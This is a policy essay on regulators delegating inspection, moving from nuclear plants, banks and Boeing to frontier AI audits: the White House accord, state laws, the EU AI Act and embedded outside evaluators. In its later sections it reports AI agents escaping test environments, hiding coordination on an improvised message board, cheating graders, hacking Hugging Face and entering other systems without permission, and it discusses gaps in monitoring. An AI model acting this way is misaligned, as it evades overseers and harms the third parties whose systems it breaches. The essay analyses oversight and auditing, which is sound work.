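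In January 1988, while the reactors were still closed, institute president Zack Pate sent the company a severe assessment that blamed corporate management as well as the control-room crews. The company's president left within weeks and its chairman retired that spring. New managers took over the nuclear division, and in April 1989 the NRC allowed the first reactor to restart.

The institute knew the company well but couldn't force it to act until the government had closed the plant. The NRC could keep the plant closed but had no direct power over the people it thought were the problem. Together they got the executives replaced, though it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The company's directors also had a strong reason of their own to want new management, because the company was paying for replacement electricity every day.

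Closing a plant removes a manager only indirectly. In 1991 the commission adopted a rule that lets it act against individuals directly, by barring people who deliberately break its requirements from nuclear work, whether or not they hold a licence.

### Banning bankers

Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, American bank supervisors can remove people directly if they establish three things. The person must have done something wrong, such as breaking the law or following an unsafe practice. The misconduct must have harmed the bank or its depositors, been likely to harm them, or benefited the person. And the person must have been dishonest or shown a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

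The accused can have a hearing before an administrative judge and can appeal to a federal court. If the supervisor wins, the order normally bars the person from the whole banking industry, and ignoring it is a crime. The supervisor can still bring a case for six years after the person resigns. When a bank or its depositors need immediate protection, the supervisor can suspend someone before the hearing.

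A removal order ends the career of the person responsible without cutting customers off from their money, as closing the bank could. A supervisor can therefore use one even against someone at a very large bank.

Removing people can be slow, though. Employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and the scandal became national news in September 2016. John Stumpf, the chief executive, retired the next month, but he didn't agree to a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty until January 2020. By then the ban could no longer improve the bank's management, but it may have worried executives elsewhere.

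The test of culpability also protects managers who are honest and diligent but not good enough at the job. A supervisor can remove them only through informal pressure or a bargain with the board. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises Wells Fargo's parent company, barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. The bank agreed to replace four directors by the end of the year. The Federal Reserve didn't lift the limit until June 2025. Because the bank stayed open and profitable throughout, the Federal Reserve could easily keep the limit in place, but the bank could also take more than seven years to meet the conditions for lifting it.

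### Why a company may not believe the threat

Suppose a production line has a fault that will do $30 million of harm and would cost the company $25 million to repair. If the regulator can only close the whole factory, which would cost the public $200 million in lost supplies and jobs, the regulator would rather put up with the fault. A company that realizes this won't pay for the repair. But if the regulator can stop just the faulty line, at a cost of $10 million to the public and $40 million to the company, it would be willing to do so, and the company is better off making the repair.

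Boeing is an extreme case of a company that is too important to close. The only other large supplier of airliners, Airbus, has a long waiting list. Philadelphia Electric, by contrast, could buy electricity from other power stations while Peach Bottom was shut. The NRC also regulated dozens of other plants, whose owners were watching. A regulator with many companies to oversee may reasonably accept a large loss in one case to make its threats to the others believable, but this reasoning is much weaker when it oversees only two or three.

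The regulator also has to find someone to do the work it takes back. The FAA could take over Boeing's final certificates because a modest number of inspectors can handle that narrow task. It had far too few engineers to take over the design approvals as well, so withdrawing the whole delegation would have stopped much of Boeing's certification work. Bank supervisors are unusually well equipped for this because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can take over a failed bank and often sells it within days.

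Companies also have to guess whether officials will still be willing to use a power next year. Ayres and Braithwaite counted the penalties above $100,000 that OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, imposed, and found none under Nixon or Ford, four under Carter, none in Reagan's first term and 57 in his second. Congress had not raised the maximum fines in the meantime, so a company that judged the risk by the wording of the law would have been wrong for most of those years.

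A harsher penalty gives the company more reason to fight it. Heyes quotes an EPA administrator who said that companies contested four out of five of his decisions in court. Heyes also describes a model in which a company can reduce its penalties either by cleaning up or by hiring lawyers. In that model, stricter standards make lawyers a better investment, and the company cleans up less.

Some regulators try to make up for a weak penalty by bargaining. Suppose a company has to obey two rules at a cost of 15 each, and the fine for breaking either is 10. It will break both. If the regulator offers to overlook one violation in return for obedience to the other rule, the company will accept, because 15 is less than the 20 it would pay in fines. But if each rule had cost only 8, the company would have obeyed both without the offer, and the offer would have cut its compliance in half. Heyes points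 out that the regulator usually doesn't know the company's costs, so it can't tell whether the offer will raise compliance or lower it.

### Smaller sanctions and a stated way back

Smaller sanctions do much to solve the problem of a company that is too important to close. The FAA limited Boeing's production, renewed its authorization for a shorter period and withdrew one type of certificate, all of which hurt the company without grounding the airlines' existing fleets. Smaller sanctions also suit a regulator with few staff, which can choose to take back only as much work as it can do.

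But they don't help the regulator find faults. In Harrington's example, a company in the lenient group faces an inspection once in ten periods. If inspectors could never recognize the fault, no company would enter the strict group, however carefully the regulator had designed that group. Gradual escalation is also the wrong approach when the next violation could be a catastrophe. When the NRC found the people in charge of two reactors asleep, it did not begin with a small fine.

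When a regulator states its conditions for returning authority, the company has something to work towards. Stated conditions would also have helped the FAA, where one group of managers proposed returning Boeing's authority without asking the group investigating pressure on its staff. Useful conditions might have been that the average number of serious faults per inspection stay below a published limit for six months, and that no open complaint of undue pressure be more than 90 days old. An official who wanted to return the authority early would then have had to explain why the conditions didn't apply.

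Publishing a measure gives the company a reason to improve its score instead of its work. If the FAA counted only problems found in finished aircraft, Boeing could satisfy it by improving what an inspector can see and neglecting what is behind the panels. The agency would need to collect some of its evidence earlier in production, at times and places the company can't predict. The conditions must also be ones the company can realistically meet, since the students who saw little chance of release mostly stopped trying.

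A company that meets the conditions for getting delegated work back may still break the rules afterwards. In Harrington's model, companies comply to get out of the strict group, then break the rule again as soon as they are out. A regulator can reduce that risk by returning the work in stages, re-checking a random sample at each stage, and agreeing with the company beforehand to take back the latest stage if the company misses a set number of faults.

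## What AI developers must control and have audited

Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began checking the safety of their own models before any government had the staff or legal power to do it. No regulator ever delegated these checks to them. Governments are now trying to add inspection to this arrangement, and in Washington that effort has started with a promise.

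### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Several developers had recently admitted that their models had escaped test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission.

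The accord has four layers. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board of directors receives all the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

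Suppose a developer cuts off a model's internet access during a test and sets an alarm for any attempt to get around the block. The internal team could check the alarm by staging an attempt, and the external auditor could repeat the check on a day it chooses. If the alarm failed in March and was still failing in June, the board committee would want to know why it hadn't been fixed.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates for the controls and audits, according to CNA (2026). The companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. The deadline for hiring the auditors is therefore a month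 before the deadline for the standards they would presumably test against. None of these dates is a deadline for finishing an audit.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord also doesn't name the auditors or set technical standards for what they must test. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that there is no single testing method. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires that it be published.

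In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one of them might hire the firm that had helped design its controls. Her remedies include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, and these remedies would probably bring business to firms like hers. But the gaps are real, since commentators who don't sell audits have noticed several of them too.

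### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois was the first state to make such audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level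 help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

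From 2028, an independent third party must audit the company's compliance every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted access to all the material it reasonably needs. However, the company may require the auditor to read documents on the premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

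In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. The auditor must also describe its methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

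This is stronger than the accord, but the auditor mostly tests whether the company has kept the promises in a document it wrote itself. Illinois has no equivalent of Braithwaite's public agency, which would approve the rules first. If one developer promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities every month and another promises to test them "when appropriate", the second can do far less testing and still get the cleaner audit. Publishing the frameworks helps a little, because outsiders can compare them and ask why one is so vague.

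The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old rules, and the ban on result-based fees doesn't stop it from replacing a strict auditor. The limits on note-taking protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't keep copies has less evidence to show anyone who later wants to check the audit. The audit provisions don't assign anyone to do that check.

### California regulates the auditors

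The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already required large developers to publish and follow a framework. The governor approved it in September 2025, and its main duties began in January 2026. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither this law nor New York's requires annual independent audits.

In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. Developers don't have to hire a designated organization, but if they do, it can charge them market rates as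 long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each designated organization sends the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and funding.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model. A later draft would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. The final law includes neither provision. A court can consider an audit done to a standard identified under the law, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, though it also makes a careless auditor's certificate less valuable. Dropping the state standards is harder to defend, because auditors will have to rely on criteria for judging auditors rather than a test for models.

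The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody outside the register may sell or conduct an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must avoid financial and business ties that would impair their independence, and they can't negotiate a job with a client while auditing it. An earlier draft would have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the register.

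The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register as premature because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's work, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal. This is a reasonable objection to treating registration as proof of quality, but a weaker one to having a register, which at least lets the state know who is doing the audits and whom to remove.

### New York, Virginia and the European Union

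New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. Illinois's thresholds and definitions closely follow those in California and in New York's law as amended, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the three states cover largely the same companies. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that has worked on some of these bills.

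The European Union's AI Act covers any company, wherever it is based, that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and there is no revenue test. Since August 2025 the provider of such a model has had to evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

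The Act doesn't require an outside audit, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 provides for some outside scrutiny. A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security agrees to give the AI Office its framework, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. It also agrees to have independent outsiders test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company can't find qualified testers. These testers examine the model itself, whereas the Illinois auditor examines whether the company followed its framework, so a company could pass either check and fail the other.

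Signing the code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025 but later signed the White House accord. Because the AI Office can also evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, the EU's rules are the closest of these to delegation under inspection.

| | Who is covered | What the company controls | Who checks from outside | What it reports | When duties begin |
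|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six signatories | Dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, including hacking | An auditor or evaluator the company hires | Audit findings, to a board committee | December 2026 to January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk, under its own framework | An auditor the company hires every year | Redacted audit; incidents within 72 hours | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
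| California SB 53 | Much the same companies | Catastrophic risk, under its own framework | No required auditor | Framework; incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | No new duties for developers | Designated organizations and registered auditors, if a company hires them | Auditors' methods and independence | Criteria by January 2028; register by January 2029 |
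| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Catastrophic risk, under its own framework | No required auditor | Framework; incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks and cybersecurity | The AI Office; under the code, usually outside evaluators too | Serious incidents; under the code, also a framework and model reports | August 2025 |

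### Incidents and whistleblowers

Illinois requires frontier developers of any size to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months.

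The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model that breaks into another company's computers, as Claude did, might not count if nobody is hurt and the damage falls far short of $1 billion. A model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls counts even if it causes no harm, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

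California's SB 53 uses a very similar definition. Under the EU code, by contrast, a signatory reports a serious cybersecurity breach linked to its model, including the theft of weights, within five days, even if nobody is hurt. The code's other deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some serious harms. The European approach seems better suited to learning from near misses, which are the only incidents most developers will ever have.

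Some incidents will reach a regulator only if an employee reports them. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks when they tell the authorities about a danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who uses the channel, and its directors and officers normally hear about the reports every quarter. Illinois also requires an internal reporting process and bans retaliation against people who disclose violations in good faith, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The EU's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

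These laws help employees who decide to speak up, but Braithwaite proposed a stronger measure, which was to give the head of a company's checking team a duty to report. Under the accord, the internal team sends its findings to the board committee, so a problem that both management and the directors prefer to tolerate can go undisclosed outside the company.

### Nobody has agreed what a safe model is

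Under Coglianese and Lazer's conditions, AI is a good candidate for rules about management. Developers use different training methods and safeguards, and change both every few months. They also know far more about their systems than officials do. An article in the National Law Review argues that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, and that outside assessment is useful because it doesn't depend on such rules.

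But the results are very hard to measure. A developer whose models have never helped anyone build a weapon may have excellent safeguards, or may not have faced a determined attacker yet. The problem is worse than at chemical plants, because engineers have studied explosions much longer than anyone has studied AI models that deceive their developers.

Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Those can help an auditor sample records, document evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, but they can't determine how well a model must resist misuse before release. The Transparency Coalition calls the 2023 risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, the only generally recognized one for AI. That is debatable now that the EU has its code. The NIST framework is voluntary and sets no limit on acceptable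 risk, and the EU code lets each company decide how much risk to accept.

An auditor can do useful work without such a limit. If a framework promises a test before any employee uses a new model, the auditor can compare the date of the test with the date of first use. Instances of unauthorized access to outside systems are also easier to count than catastrophes. An auditor could compare a developer's list of incidents with its network logs, much as Zou and his colleagues compared gaps in air monitors' data with pollution alerts. Many unlisted incidents would show that the developer's monitoring was failing.

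The companies may write the missing standard themselves, since the accord commits them to meet regularly for that purpose. They have the expertise, but they could also choose tests that they already pass or that smaller rivals can't afford. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings also raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

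### Whether a voluntary start is enough

The best argument for the accord is speed. Its signatories are supposed to have auditors a year before the Illinois duty begins. In that year, auditors can find out what access they need and which controls they can test, and legislators can see what went wrong before they set the details in law. A premature standard could make every company spend its effort on the wrong test. The accord allows for the measures to become law later, and Crowell & Moring reports that Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes many of the same principles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start" (Basu, 2026).

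The companies also have their own reasons to keep the promise, since a customer is unlikely to connect a model to its systems if the model might break into someone else's. Companies made an earlier set of commitments to the White House in 2023. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites an MIT Technology Review article that found progress on testing and cybersecurity, but more work to do on public reporting about what the systems could do. It isn't clear that the commitments caused this progress. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories in late 2024 whether they would stand by the commitments under a new president, only some said explicitly that they would.

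The case against relying on the accord is that nobody can enforce it. Nobody could enforce Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, either in the years when King and Lenox found no sign that it helped. The accord adds outside auditors, but if only the board sees their reports, customers and officials can't tell a demanding audit from a superficial one.

The threat of government action drives self-policing in the model by DeMarzo and his colleagues, but that threat is also weak at the federal level. Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules and told companies to police themselves. The prospect of compulsory audits in Illinois may do more to make developers take voluntary audits seriously, at least if they expect the 2028 auditors to ask what those audits found.

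The accord therefore makes more sense as a trial of auditing than as a substitute for law. To learn much from the trial, the task force would need to see the auditors' reports, including their methods and what each company excluded from the audit. The task force could request the reports without new legislation, but companies could refuse.

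## What outside evaluators can establish inside an AI developer

Outside researchers had worked inside several AI developers before the accord's signatories promised to hire auditors. Most of these researchers came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests whether AI models could cause catastrophes. How much they could establish depended largely on what each company let them see and publish.

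### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, and 47 co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, an auditor depends heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, an auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company.

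| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's word | What the audit can support | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough to test a particular system | Heavy | Claims about that system | Yes, the best of current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information about models and the company | Less | Claims about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Little | Claims that rest on few assumptions | No |
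| 4 | Deep enough to expose deception | Least | A finding that the company has hidden nothing important | No |

Suppose a developer says its staff use no model more capable than the one it gave the auditor. At level 1, the auditor tests that model and takes the company's word that staff use nothing more capable. At level 2, it might also interview staff and read records of internal use. At level 4, it would presumably have to account for all of the company's computing power to be sure that no hidden model exists. TÜV Rheinland, which relied on the papers PIP showed it, would have been near the bottom of this scale.

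Brundage now runs AVERI, which promotes AI audits, and several of his co-authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which carry out evaluations. They have an interest in more auditing, but they also admit that nobody can yet deliver the top two levels, which does not help them promote audits.

Evaluators, like developers, have information they need to keep secret. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. A developer that knew the prompts could prepare its model for them, much as KPMG's staff went back over the files they knew inspectors would open.

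### One report on four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could set up a "rogue deployment", in which they run without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally.

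METR concluded that agents in use between 16 February and 16 March could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR's report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But they could redact non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had left. Readers therefore can't tell whether the four companies in the report are the only ones that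 took part.

METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although customers and regulators would find those especially useful.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI's internal controls partly worked. According to OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack. On 27 June, staff traced a different security incident to the same board.

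Apparently nobody told the safety and security leaders who needed to know about this. *What Happened*, a commentary on the incident, adds that the agents used the board so heavily that they crashed a server. Staff rebuilt the server and let training continue, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face whose models were responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

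Braithwaite's duty to report would not have helped much here, because the warning seems to have stopped before it reached anyone senior enough to overrule it. A simpler rule would have been more useful, such as requiring staff to tell the head of security within a day of finding agents communicating without permission. An outside auditor could test that rule by planting a harmless sign of such activity and timing the response.

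OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. When it replayed the recorded activity through the new system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a separate September incident, the system flagged within 15 minutes a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

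The September incident is better evidence than the replay, which OpenAI ran itself on an attack its engineers had already studied, so a good result was likely. Faster alerts would also have solved only part of the earlier problem, since people had already seen the message board and no action followed.

### What outsiders could reconstruct

OpenAI let three researchers into its San Francisco offices to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI first invited them for two days from 29 July and asked them back twice, for a total of six days. They could read the agents' logs only on the premises, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article that the Indian paper republished. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

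The team still learned a great deal. OpenAI's researchers had accidentally given the agents impossible tasks, and the agents wrongly believed that their grading system would fail them for cheating. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of the cheating effort. Cotra said the team's view changed substantially over the six days, and that they learned how the agents had organized themselves only on the last day, so they would have published a different account if they'd had only two days.

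The investigation covered only part of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives its period as 26 June to 13 July, while Greenblatt describes 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI defined for the incident. Both periods exclude the sighting in May and everything after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important than the part his colleague Greenblatt had investigated.

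OpenAI published its own report, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It covers the full two months in less depth, and one of its lessons is that security controls should be independent of one another. But *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that the report quotes almost no reasoning from the models or from employees. So the outsiders explained the agents' behaviour fairly well, but the public still depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why so little came of what its staff discovered in May and June.

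### Three weeks with the monitoring system

Another pilot overlapped with that investigation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI used to monitor its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They used OpenAI's devices and had an escort on site.

The outside evaluators found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI reports that it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this when they published in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

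The evaluators could return to check the repairs and report only how many had worked. This would keep the details of the security system's weaknesses confidential, which there are good reasons to do. The visit should take little work, because the evaluators would already know where to look.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord.

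According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, Apollo Research has the largest assignment, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It gets access to selected models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour, and can talk to some researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI against rumours, but it may also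 keep the most useful information employees have out of the reports if no document records it.

METR will study misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour a model's developers didn't intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A second assessment, of the monitoring system, still depends on agreement about its scope.

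Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A follow-up of about eight weeks, with broader access, is due in early 2027. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models as they run, will act more like a consultant than an auditor. It will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, although it will also publish some of what it learns.

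As Zvi points out, none of the four assignments involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Auditors in Illinois will have to check this from 2028, so these pilots will give OpenAI little practice for those audits.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic made its pledge first, on 12 September, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to its staff and systems. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access.

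Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, and it compared the arrangement to regulators keeping permanent inspectors in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank can't choose its inspectors, and they answer to a supervisor that can punish the bank.

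METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish. It is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

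The first large METR study of Anthropic came from an earlier project, which co-founder Sam McCandlish described as separate from the pledge. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had access to data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though that share is very uncertain.

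METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, but they know this. In the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, the evaluators could not have told readers that they had to rely on the evaluators' judgement.

METR also publicly disagreed with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR would probably have left that out if it had only wanted to be invited back.

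| Engagement | Outside team | Time | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR | 16 February to 16 March | Best internal models and company information | No company veto; redactions; silent exit |
| Hugging Face investigation | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six days in July and August | More than 1,000 transcripts, on site | OpenAI set the scope and could redact |
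| OpenAI monitoring pilot | One each from METR and Redwood | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents, some staff | Public summary only; redactions not disclosable |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people | Four months from November | Selected models and records, approved staff | Two reports; Apollo can explain redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks from November | Selected models, alignment tests and results | Nothing on internal-only models |
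| Research speed at Anthropic | METR | 12 August to 29 October | Internal data and staff interviews | Heavy redactions, which METR disclosed |
| Embedded team at Anthropic | Six from METR | From October | Close to that of internal risk teams | No veto; METR can challenge redactions |

### Access and trade secrets

Critics said OpenAI's agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would discourage employees who want to report a manager.

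Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research teams. The magazine's parent company, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, which OpenAI denies. The lawsuit is a reason to check the magazine's account, but the assessors' own announcements confirm many of the limits it describes.

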